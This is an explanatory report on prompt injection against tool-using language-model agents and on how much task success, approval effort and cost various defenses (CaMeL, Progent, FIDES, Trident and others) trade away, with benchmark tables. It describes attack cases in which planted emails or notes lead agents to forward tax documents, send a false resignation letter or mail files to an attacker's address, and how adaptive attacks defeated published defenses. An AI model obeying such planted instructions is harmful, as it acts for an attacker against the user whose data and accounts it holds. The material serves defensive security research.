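# Whether users and deployers will accept agent defenses that cost task success

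## Agents, prompt injection and what a guarantee costs

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to send email, run commands, browse the web or move money for a user. Attackers exploit this by planting instructions in the material an agent reads. Some defenses rule out certain attacks altogether, but the agent then completes fewer tasks, stops more often to ask permission, or loses features. Whether such defenses come into use depends on users and on deployers, the companies and administrators that deploy an agent and set its defaults for others.

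### How an agent comes to obey a stranger

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent receives standing instructions from its developer and a request from its user. It may look up further material and reason about a plan, and then it generates a tool call, which is a short structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. A call to an email tool, for instance, includes a recipient and a text. Ordinary software carries out the call and returns the result, which is added to what the model has already read, and the model generates the next call. The instructions, request and results are all in one running text. Part of that text is untrusted data, meaning content that an attacker could have written, such as web pages and incoming email.

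Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize the day's unread email. One message, from a stranger, tells the assistant to forward the user's tax documents to a given address. The assistant treats this as an order and sends them. This is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content an agent reads in an attempt to make it act for the attacker. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives nearly the same example and demonstrates an attack on the company's own browser agent. In the demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email led the agent to send the chief executive a resignation letter instead.

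Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this by sending commands and data separately. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models may never get an equivalent fix. A model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text before it, and nothing in that process marks some of the text as instructions and the rest as data.

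Models have become harder to fool, but some attacks still succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models of the time. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least resistant.

### Lowering the odds and ruling an attack out

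Microsoft (2025), describing how it protects its own products, divides defenses into probabilistic and deterministic ones. A probabilistic defense uses training, prompts or classifiers to make harm less likely, but does not rule it out. One of Microsoft's techniques puts a special character between the words of an outside document and tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way. This makes an attack less likely to succeed, but the attacker can try again.

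Prompt injection is much more likely to succeed when an attacker can try repeatedly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites attack success rates against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If each attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed more than 99% of the time, so some targets evidently resisted repeated attempts, though most did not.

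In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated twelve published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to draw forbidden output from a model) by adapting their attacks to each defense. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. This result is a main reason researchers want guarantees.

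A guarantee-based defense uses fixed rules outside the model to rule out a class of harmful actions, given stated assumptions. The model may still follow a planted instruction, but the surrounding software blocks the resulting action. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle behind several such designs: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger a consequential action. Designs commonly use information-flow control, in which software labels data by source and secrecy and allows an action only if the labels permit it. David C relays a simpler version, in which an agent that processes text from some party should hold only that party's privileges. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no access to the user's tax documents, but it also couldn't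 send them to an accountant who asks for them by email.

A guarantee covers less than the word suggests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that must send the day's schedule to the user's boss. Before it opens the calendar, the agent commits to a plan of reading today's entries and then writing to the boss's address. A planted calendar entry cannot add a recipient or a further step, but it can change the text the boss receives. Likewise, rules that restrict an agent's actions do not stop a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary.

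Other gaps lie in the assumptions:

- The model can make mistakes within the rules. If they allow it to delete files in a folder, it can delete the wrong file, with no attacker involved. One such failure is overreach, an agent's action beyond what the user asked for.
- The rules can be wrong. Someone has to write them, and a permission that is too wide lets an attack pass as an allowed action.
- A trusted source can carry malicious instructions. Most designs trust whatever the user types, and users sometimes paste in text from an attacker's website.
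- Data can leak indirectly. Microsoft notes that an attacker who can observe whether an agent called a tool learns something from that alone.
- The software that applies the rules can have bugs. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 systems that let users set permissions for agents and found none whose enforcement the designers had formally verified.

Guarantee-based defenses have also undergone little of the adaptive testing that broke other defenses. Narisetty and colleagues tried one handmade adaptive attack on Progent, a research system that checks every tool call against a list of permissions. It succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a standard attack. This is weak evidence because it covers only one adaptive attack on a small model, and it comes from a company that builds its own tools on the same principle.

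OpenAI has described deterministic guarantees against prompt injection as "challenging", while David C advises designers to rely more on deterministic safeguards. The two positions are compatible, because a safeguard can limit the damage even when an injection succeeds. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can grant refunds. Customers will sometimes deceive the worker, so the company's software caps the refunds.

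### Measuring protection and loss

Researchers usually test a defense on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks in a simulated workplace. *AgentDojo* (2024), the most widely used benchmark for prompt injection, supplies the standard measures. Task success, which papers call utility, is the share of a user's tasks that the agent completes. Testers measure it with and without an attack. Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal.

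The Progent test shows how the two can move. All figures below are averages over three runs with an attack under way.

| Application | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, with Progent | Task success, undefended | Task success, with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace (email, calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |

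In banking, the defense did not reduce the number of tasks the agent completed. In the workspace application, it halved that number, even though no attack had succeeded without it. Narisetty and colleagues used a small open model both to run the agent and to write Progent's permissions, so a stronger model might lose fewer tasks. They also tested only eight user tasks per application. Prospective users most need to know how much the defense would reduce task completion in their own kind of work, which an average over the three applications would hide.

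Much of the loss in task success comes from over-defense, which is the blocking of harmless actions or content that the task needs. *InjecGuard* (2024) found that filter models flagged harmless sentences because they contained the word "ignore". A subtler form of over-defense appears when an agent has to learn from outside text what to do next. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, counted only 6 such tasks among AgentDojo's 97, so a defense could score well on that benchmark by holding the agent to its first plan. They built 60 tasks that all require replanning and include a helpful third-party instruction, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. Almost all of the ten defenses they tested, which included both probabilistic and guarantee-based ones, either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work.

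Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that whatever the agent's design, an attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden transfer of information looks legitimate, and that a defender who tightens the rules in response will block some legitimate transfers.

### Failed tasks, interruptions and removed features

Suppose a user asks an agent to read an email and, if it proposes a meeting, add the meeting to the calendar. This task requires untrusted text to cause an action, which a strict rule forbids. The defense can block the calendar entry, in which case the task fails, or interrupt the user to ask for approval. The deployer can also deny calendar access to every agent that reads email, but then the user loses a feature.

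Benchmarks capture failed tasks better than the other drawbacks of agent defenses. CaMeL, a system from Google and ETH Zurich with a provable defense, completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Such counts miss some failures, however. University of Illinois' *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026) describes an agent that translates product reviews, one of which contains a planted command. The agent should translate the command like any other sentence, but a defended model may drop it and still produce a fluent translation. With SecAlign, a probabilistic defense that works through training, two models ignored or merely processed 99.3% of planted commands, but they preserved the needed content in only 71% to 74% of cases. Further training recovered much of the loss on editing tasks.

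Human approval interrupts users because they must allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. In Microsoft's Outlook, for example, the assistant drafts an email but the user has to send it. If an agent asks for approval twenty times and then completes the task, AgentDojo's standard measures would count it as fully successful and leave out the attention those requests took from the user.

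A removed feature can be hard to see in the figures too, since people stop requesting what a product no longer offers. Users hardly notice some removals. Microsoft blocked a trick in which an assistant displayed an image whose web address contained stolen data, so that the user's browser sent the data when it fetched the image. Few people needed such images. OpenAI's advice to use its browser agent in logged-out mode takes away more, because the agent then cannot reach the user's accounts.

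Defenses also add computing time, and Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), the largest group of research papers discusses these drawbacks only in qualitative or theoretical terms.

### How people refuse a defense

A defense can fail to win acceptance without an announced decision, simply because nobody adopts it. The research literature mainly aims for defenses that require little effort from the user, specify rules formally and enforce them deterministically. Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026 and found these features nearly absent. Where deterministic enforcement existed, it mostly took the form of approval requests. Developers and deployers made that choice, and users of those products never had the chance to accept or reject the alternative.

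Users can also switch a defense off, if the product lets them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode that bypasses permission checks. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission, and Michael and Roesner found no way to turn the requests off, so a user who disliked them could only stop using the feature. Much depends on whether protection is on by default (opt-out) or off until someone turns it on (opt-in).

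Users can also reject a defense less visibly, by granting broad exceptions. A user who chooses "Always allow" for a tool leaves the defense on but loses its protection for that tool. Exceptions can last longer than the task that required them. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, a session that had received access to a folder kept it, and the user could not revoke it within the app.

Finally, people approve requests without reading them. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as people face many similar requests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues count tired reviewers who approve unsafe actions as a safety risk in their own right. High approval rates in coding agents are consistent with fatigue, but the rates would also be high if users read every request and found nearly all of them harmless.

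The person who refuses a defense often doesn't bear the loss from an attack. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives developers, deployers and users separate roles in securing agents. An employee who clicks through a warning may expose the employer's files, and a deployer who drops a defense to keep customers satisfied may expose those customers' files.

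What people say they prefer may not match what they do. Someone can say in a survey that an agent should always ask before it sends a file, then choose "Always allow" the next morning with a deadline an hour away. The click is better evidence of what that person will tolerate at work, because the survey answer involved no tradeoff, but it also depends on the options on the screen. If the only alternative to constant requests is no protection, choosing it is weak evidence of how the same person would respond to a defense that seldom interrupts. Inaction is even harder to interpret, because a user who leaves an opt-out protection on may want it or may never have opened the settings page.

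## CaMeL: how much task success a provable defense loses

Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL in 2025. Researchers often compare newer defenses with it, so several rival teams have measured how many tasks it causes an agent to fail. Their results range from a loss that many users would overlook to an agent failing every task in the test.

### How CaMeL carries out a request

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that CaMeL builds on the dual-LLM pattern, which he proposed in 2023. The pattern divides the agent's work between two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted data so that the privileged model never sees it. The software stores the quarantined model's output under a label such as "summary 1", which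 the privileged model can use to have the output displayed to the user without reading it.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. Bob's email address and the name of the document are both in the meeting notes. An attacker who can write to the notes adds a false address for Bob. Under the dual-LLM pattern, the attacker cannot add a step to the plan. But the quarantined model may still pick out the false address, and the privileged model, which has not seen the address, then sends the document there.

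CaMeL closes this gap by keeping track of where each value came from:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and emails it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program line by line. It fetches the notes and tags them as untrusted.
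3. The quarantined model extracts the name and the address. Both inherit the untrusted tag, because they come from the notes.
4. Before the interpreter calls the email tool, it compares the tags with a policy. A policy might always allow reading a file, but allow an email only to a recipient the user already trusts.
5. If Bob's address is on the trusted list, the email goes out. If it isn't, the interpreter refuses or asks the user to approve.

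The tags can also record who may read a piece of data, so if the attacker changes the document's name instead of the address, the policy can stop the agent from sending Bob a file he isn't allowed to read.

The design also has a privacy benefit. The quarantined model's task is easier, so a small model on the user's own computer could do it. The company that runs the larger model would then never see the notes.

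Someone still has to write and update the policies. CaMeL's developers acknowledged this burden and the risk of approval fatigue. Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first credible defense he had seen that didn't just add more AI, but he was nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. He still found them hard himself after two decades of work on application security.

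### The same benchmark, with losses from 8% to 58%

In its developers' own test, CaMeL cut task success on AgentDojo from 84% to 77%. The agent therefore lost about 8% (7 / 84) of the tasks it would otherwise have completed, or roughly one in twelve.

Three other teams have since run CaMeL on AgentDojo while testing their own defenses, and all three found larger losses. Their results appear in *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) and *Trident* (2026). The figures below are for runs without an attack.

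| Test | Model | Undefended | With CaMeL | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's developers | as published | 84% | 77% | 8% |
| He and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 | 57.6% | 38.0% | 34% |
| He and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8% | 37.0% | 38% |
| *Trident* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.6% | 46.4% | 46% |
| *Trident* | GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | 42.3% | 49% |
| Xu and colleagues | average of 15 open models, mostly small | 59.4% | 24.9% | 58% |

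Rival teams have little reason to set CaMeL up to perform well, but the Trident and CapLite teams both used its developers' code and policies, and the results agree well enough that poor setup is unlikely to explain all of the difference. Some of the difference comes from how a test treats a blocked action. In the Trident team's test, a refusal ended the run, whereas a real user could have approved the email to Bob and let the task finish.

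The model also matters, because it has to write a program that runs. Xu and colleagues found that 8 of the 15 models they tested failed to do this in more than 15% of attempts. The worst failed in 68% of attempts, usually because it returned no code.

CaMeL loses less task success when the agent is under attack. He and colleagues averaged results across four kinds of attack on Gemini 2.5 and found that the agent completed 42.5% of tasks with CaMeL and 42.7% without it. The gap was small because the attacks diverted the undefended agent from its tasks. Most users seldom meet an attack, however, so day to day they would notice the larger loss that occurs without one.

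### AgentDyn: tasks that change along the way

Li and colleagues pointed out that few of AgentDojo's tasks need replanning. *Trident* cites a looser count of 20 tasks in which the agent's next action depends on data it has yet to read, which is still only about a fifth of the total. AgentDyn, which Li and colleagues published in February 2026, has 60 tasks covering online shopping, software projects on GitHub and daily life. It pairs them with 28 attacker goals to make 560 attack cases.

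The tasks are also longer, averaging 7.1 steps compared with 3.49 in AgentDojo, and each involves about three applications instead of one or two. The agent chooses from 33 tools on average instead of 20.

Two of the defenses in the test, Progent and DRIFT, are looser than CaMeL. In Progent, a model writes a list of permissions from the user's request and revises it as results come in. Like CaMeL, DRIFT starts from a plan, but a second check can accept a step outside the plan if it fits the request. Meta SecAlign, like SecAlign, relies on training and has no outside rules. The agent used GPT-4o in every row below except the last.

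| Defense | Tasks completed, of 60 | Task success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 4 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 18 | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 33 | 55.0% | 9.0% |

CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the 12 models that Li and colleagues tried, so its perfect security score is no better than an agent would get by doing nothing.

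The comparison with GPT-4o, which makes Meta SecAlign's 55% look like protection with no loss of task success, is misleading. Meta SecAlign is a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B, and ordinary Llama 3.3 completed only 10% of AgentDyn's tasks. He and colleagues saw a similar improvement on AgentDojo and traced much of it to the security training happening to correct a punctuation error. Ordinary Llama often leaves the closing brace off a tool call, which makes the call fail. Attack success fell only from 11.9% for ordinary Llama to 9.0% for Meta SecAlign. Even that comparison is uncertain, because a model that fails most of the user's tasks probably fails many of the attacker's too.

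### Why a plan made in advance fails

In one AgentDyn situation, a user asks the agent to make a purchase that comes to more than $500. The bank then requires a one-time code, which it sends to the user's inbox. A program written from the request alone would search for the product and try to pay for it. It would have no line that opens the inbox, so the payment would fail and the program would end.

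CaMeL's programs can contain conditions, so the privileged model could have added a line that looks for a code if the bank requires one, but it would have had to anticipate that requirement before seeing the bank's response. Nobody can write such a line for every login page, missing folder or conflicting file that might come up. An ordinary agent can read the bank's message and work out what to do next, but this also allows an attacker to direct the agent by planting a message.

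Even a program with the right steps can fail, because the policy may forbid it from using the values it needs. The Trident team built a benchmark, ReplanInject, with 45 tasks. In 43 of them, part of the plan depends on what the agent reads. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed the task in 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, the policy blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker because the call depended on untrusted data. A better planner would not prevent these blocks, since the policy was working as intended. In another 377 runs, the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed.

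The looser defenses fail for related reasons. Li and colleagues found that Progent's model could not reliably choose the right permissions from a large set of tools, and that its errors built up over a long task until it had blocked almost every useful tool. DRIFT did better because it can accept new steps, but it still relied heavily on its first plan.

Defenses that don't use a plan also reduced task success. GPT-4o completed no tasks with ProtectAI's filter, which looks for suspicious instructions in incoming text, because the filter could not distinguish a bank's request for a code from an attack.

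### How far AgentDyn's result reaches

Every task in AgentDyn needs replanning, so CaMeL's 0% applies only to tasks of that kind. Suppose 30% of a user's tasks need replanning and CaMeL completes none of them, but keeps 92% of the undefended agent's successes on the rest, as its published result suggests. If the undefended agent does equally well on both kinds, CaMeL completes 0.92 × 0.70, or about 64%, of the tasks that agent would have completed. If 5% of tasks need replanning, the figure is about 87%. The share of tasks that need replanning affects the result more than anything else in the calculation, but neither AgentDojo nor AgentDyn measures that share in real use.

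CaMeL's score of zero on AgentDyn may also partly reflect how Li and colleagues chose their tasks. A team not involved in AgentDyn found that CaMeL completed 7% to 9% of ReplanInject's tasks when there was no attack, which is still a very poor result.

A more serious objection is that the tests excluded human approval. Agents in early runs often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, which lowered their scores, so Li and colleagues told them to complete all tasks without asking. This allows a clean comparison of automatic performance, but it removes the usual way around a strict rule. In the Trident team's AgentDojo runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, approvals raised the task success of FIDES, a Microsoft defense, from 38.1% to 84.5%. A user who could confirm the purchase might therefore get much more out of a strict defense than AgentDyn suggests, though they would have to be interrupted.

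The main results use older models, such as GPT-4o from 2024. Li and colleagues chose them because newer models have probably seen the standard attacks in training, which would make any defense look good. They also tested some newer models. Without a defense, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of the tasks, and only 0.9% of the attacks on it succeeded. Its task success fell to 16.7% with Progent and 28.3% with DRIFT. With CaMeL it again fell to zero, so using a stronger model did not make up for CaMeL's fixed plan.

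These figures weaken the case for a defense, but they come from weak attacks. Going by them alone, a deployer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would expect the agent to lose most of its usefulness in return for stopping fewer than one attack in a hundred. When Li and colleagues wrote attacks to fit each scenario, the success rate against the same model rose to 3.0%. They acknowledge that attack research lags behind defense research, and a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

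Three of AgentDyn's authors also built DRIFT, which outperformed the other defenses that restrict an agent's actions. They may have written tasks that expose the weaknesses they had already tried to fix. But DRIFT still did poorly, completing only one of the 60 tasks with GPT-5.1. The ranking of the defenses is therefore less certain than the broader finding that plan-based defenses fail many tasks when the plan has to change.

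### Tokens, delay and money

An agent that completes its task under a defense can still be too slow or expensive. Xu and colleagues give the most direct comparison, because they ran several defenses on the same 15 open models and counted the tokens each defense used per task. The attack success figures are for AgentDojo's standard attack.

| Defense | Task success, no attack | Attack success | Tokens per task |
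|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 16.7% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 4.9% | 63,400 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 1.5% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 0.1% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0% | 17,100 |

CaMeL used more than three times as many tokens as the undefended agent, partly because the model gets up to ten chances to repair a program that does not run. A study by He and colleagues found that a task took 165 seconds with CaMeL and 11 seconds without it on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 105 seconds instead of 14 on Llama 3.3. The Trident team calculated that the price rose from 1.2 cents to 3.4 cents per AgentDojo run with GPT-4.1. Many users would notice a wait of nearly three minutes, though few would object to paying two extra cents.

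Xu and colleagues' CapLite avoids most of the computing overhead because no model writes a program or a policy. Fixed code sorts the tools into those that only read, such as "get" and "search", and those that change something, such as "send" and "pay". The model commits to a list of changes before the agent reads any outside data. The code then allows each change only if the recipient, amount or other key value appears in the user's request, or if the user confirms the change.

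None of 13,935 standard attacks succeeded against CapLite, which also used fewer tokens than the undefended agent. But it completed 53% fewer tasks than that agent. In 43% of the failures, the list of changes lacked one that the task needed. Another weakness is that CapLite sometimes has to ask the user to confirm information. It would ask about Bob's address, for example, because the address appears only in the notes. The test left such questions unanswered and counted the tasks as failures, but they made up only 8% to 12% of the total.

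CapLite's guarantee covers which changes the agent makes and whom or what they affect. Planted text can still alter the wording of an email, the date of an appointment or the agent's final answer to the user.

The comparison also shows the effects of a weak model's errors when it helps to write its own defense. Errors in Progent's permissions let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models, while errors in CaMeL's programs mostly made tasks fail, and only 20 of 13,935 attacks against CaMeL succeeded. A deployer who cares most about security would prefer failed tasks to successful attacks, but users are much more likely to notice failed tasks.

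### Agents that type commands

AgentDojo and AgentDyn give the agent separate tools with labeled inputs, so a defense can check the recipient of an email. Many coding agents instead type commands into a shell, a text interface for controlling a computer. A shell command is free text that can do almost anything, and it has no labeled input for a recipient.

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 40 tasks and 56 attacks for agents of this kind. They adapted Progent and CaMeL to the shell and tested each on five models. Neither adaptation clearly reduced attack success on any model. The only clear change was an increase with Progent, from 6.5% to 27.1% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both adaptations also usually lowered task success. With GPT-4o mini, it fell from 54.0% to 31.5% with the CaMeL-style defense and to 17.0% with Progent.

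Nguyen and colleagues did not port CaMeL's interpreter or its quarantined model. They kept only the principle that the policy comes from the user's request and untrusted data cannot change it. Their results therefore do not refute CaMeL's guarantee, but they show that a company could not attach such a policy to an existing coding agent and expect the published protection. Meta SecAlign needed no adaptation because the defense is in the model itself. Its smaller version cut attack success by 55% and its larger version by 74%, although 7.8% of attacks still succeeded against the larger version.

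### Designs that recover tasks

Newer systems let the agent change its plan, but each provides less certainty than CaMeL. In *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a main agent passes each tool call to a worker agent with a separate memory. The worker reads the untrusted data and returns only values in a fixed format, so a long planted instruction never reaches the main agent. On AgentDojo, the system completed 64.4% of tasks, compared with 63.5% for the undefended agent, and 0.78% of attacks succeeded.

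AgentSys gives up the security of a fixed plan. The main agent chooses its next step after it sees the returned values, so an attacker who can influence those values may influence the step. The low attack rate was measured only against particular attacks. All four authors also worked on AgentDyn, and the design addresses their own criticism of fixed plans. However, AgentDojo contains few tasks that would test it.

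AttriGuard, a defense by He and colleagues, works differently. Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, the software runs that step again with a rewritten version of the outside data that keeps the facts but weakens any instructions. If the agent doesn't propose the call again, an instruction in the data probably caused it, so the software blocks the call. With AttriGuard, an agent using Gemini 2.5 completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 58% undefended. An agent using Llama 3.3 completed 54%, compared with 60% undefended. A task took 32 to 41 seconds.

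In He and colleagues' AgentDojo comparison, no standard attack succeeded against AttriGuard, but they state that it is not provably secure. When they let an automated attacker adapt to it, 6.6% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 succeeded. They also left out tasks in which the user lets outside text decide entirely what the agent does, such as "complete the to-do list in this file". An attacker who can write to the file can add an item that looks exactly like the work the user asked for.

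Trident, from November 2026, keeps a mathematical guarantee but weakens it in a controlled way. Suppose a manager forwards a caterer's email, and the user asks the agent to handle whatever it requests. Trident's planning model never reads the email. It sends a second model questions that have a limited set of answers, and that model reads the email but has no tools. Whether the email contains an invoice is a yes-or-no question, so the answer reveals 1 bit of information. Which of three approved vendors sent it reveals log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The amount stays hidden from the planning model. Before any model reads the email, a third model writes a policy that caps the payment and allows it only to the account in the company's records, so an attacker can't redirect the money by adding new bank details to the email.

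Trident's software adds up these bits and stops when they reach a budget. With a budget of β bits for answers and σ bits for signals such as "that call failed", an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) courses of action for the agent, if the models' random choices and the user's decisions are held fixed. A combined budget of 3 bits therefore allows at most eight courses. With both budgets at zero, the attacker cannot change the agent's course, which is close to CaMeL's guarantee.

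The limit is loose in practice. The typical ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for signals, depending on the model. A budget of 24 bits allows nearly 17 million courses of action. The Trident team set the budgets so high that they never took effect, and credits its results to the sealed text, the policies and the user's review. The stronger part of the guarantee is that every action must pass an administrator's fixed policy, which neither the agent nor the user can override.

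Trident recovers many of the tasks that CaMeL loses. On ReplanInject with GPT-4.1 and no attack, it completed 60.7% of tasks, compared with 7.4% for CaMeL and about 86% for the undefended agent. Under attack, Trident completed 54.2%, while the undefended agent fell to 20.2%. Trident's developers wrote both the benchmark and the main policies, which may have raised its scores, although a generic set of policies did almost as well.

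They also read 48 of the failed runs, and only one had failed because it needed sealed text. In most of the others, a model had made an ordinary mistake, such as choosing the wrong record. More capable models might therefore complete more tasks without changing the security rules, which is much less likely for a design that fixes the whole plan in advance.

Trident costs 10 to 24 cents per ReplanInject run, and an average run takes 34 seconds with GPT-4.1 and 96 seconds with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also asks the user for approval about once per attacked run, and its task scores assume that the user always grants it. A user who did so would let 3.4% to 4.8% of the attacks succeed, while a user who refused every request that showed the attacker's action would stop them all. With a limit of one approval per task, Trident's task success rate under attack falls from 54–74%, depending on the model,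 to 48–59%.

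## Microsoft's information-flow agents: counting human approvals as part of the cost

Tests of CaMeL and competing defenses usually count a blocked action as a failure. In the Trident team's runs, FIDES, an information-flow defense from Microsoft, completed many more tasks when a user could approve blocked actions.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the usual comparison between defended and undefended agents is unfair. The defended agent gets no human help, while the undefended agent carries out every action without asking, as if someone had approved each one. Many products do ask for approval. GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, asks the user before it changes a file or runs a command. If the undefended agent also had to ask before every consequential action, and nobody answered, its task-completion score on AgentDojo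 with OpenAI's o3-mini model would fall from 62.5% to 24.3%.

Kolluri and colleagues therefore count human approvals against an agent, along with failed tasks. Most of them work at Microsoft, and the new measure favors the kind of defense Microsoft builds. Still, they are right that the older comparison leaves out the approvals that undefended agents need.

### Trusted and secret labels

FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label can simply be public or secret, but the more useful version lists who may read the data.

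When an agent produces something from several sources, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. One untrusted source makes the whole result untrusted, and only people who could read every source may read the result. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has written too. A reply based on both emails has the label

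{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so the agent may not send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out. Nobody attacks the agent in this example. The labels prevent an ordinary indiscretion.

The model's context, meaning the text it has read so far, also has labels. Once the model reads a stranger's email, the context becomes untrusted, and so does every later decision.

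Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against one or both of two policies:

- **Trusted action.** The agent may act only if it decided to do so in a trusted context and the inputs that matter, such as the recipient of a payment, are trusted too.
- **Permitted flow.** The agent may send data only to people who are already allowed to read it.

Consequential actions such as payments must satisfy the trusted-action policy. Tools that send data out need to satisfy only one of the two policies. Alex can therefore tell the agent to send Marco the figures, as long as the agent decides to do so in a trusted context, but a planted instruction can't cause the same disclosure. Harmless calls, such as searching the user's own calendar, always pass. When a call fails the check, the software blocks it or asks the user.

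### How Prudentia avoids asking

FIDES, like CaMeL, keeps untrusted data in variables that the main model can use without reading. It also lets the main model open a variable and change its plan in response, which CaMeL does not. But opening a variable makes the context untrusted, so each later consequential action needs approval.

FIDES doesn't give its model the policies, so the model may open a variable unnecessarily and be blocked several steps later. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on FIDES to prevent this. Prudentia's tool descriptions state which policy applies to each tool. Before the model opens a variable, it must explain why it needs to and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse the data. Endorsement changes the data's label from untrusted to trusted.

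Suppose a colleague emails a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential action. The agent must ask for approval ten times if it opens the email without the user's endorsement, but if the user endorses the email first, it can carry out all ten items without asking again.

That single answer carries more risk than any of the ten it replaces. If an attacker wrote the fourth item, the user would see that action just before it happened if each request came separately. With endorsement, the user has to spot the bad item while reading the whole list.

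Prudentia can also skip endorsement when it isn't needed. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked for a summary of three appointments and a link to reset a password. The agent only had to show the user what the appointment descriptions and the email contained, so it opened them without endorsement and finished the task without asking for approval. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer a similar blanket release for secret data, because whether someone should receive a secret depends on the situation.

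### Two measures of human approval

Let τᵢ be the sequence of tool calls an agent makes on task i, and let v(τᵢ) be the number of those calls that fail the policy check and so need approval. For n tasks, Kolluri and colleagues define:

Human approvals (HITL load) = Σ v(τᵢ), summed over completed tasks only

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / n

HITL stands for "human in the loop" and TCR for "task completion rate". TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent completes with no human approvals, and TCR@∞ is the share it completes when any number of approvals is allowed.

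Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. It completes three, with 0, 1 and 4 approvals, and fails the fourth after asking for approval six times. The number of human approvals is 5. TCR@0 is 25%, TCR@1 is 50% and TCR@4 is 75%.

The six requests on the failed task are not counted. Kolluri and colleagues excluded such requests because agents on failed tasks mostly repeated blocked actions, which a person would notice and stop. But a person would still have to answer a few requests before noticing. The rule also makes an agent that fails more often appear to need fewer approvals. With GPT-4o, FIDES needed 7.8 approvals compared with 59.4 for the undefended agent, but it also completed fewer tasks, 56.3% compared with 72.2%.

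### Fewer approvals on AgentDojo

Kolluri and colleagues ran four agents on AgentDojo without attacks and assumed that the user approved every request. The basic agent asks before every consequential action. The second agent works the same way, except that it uses labels to skip approval requests that the policies make unnecessary. The figures are averages over five runs with o3-mini.

| Agent | Human approvals | Completed with none | Completed with at most one | Completed with any number |
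|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 48.2 | 24.3% | 54.4% | 62.5% |
| Basic with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% | 58.8% | 62.5% |
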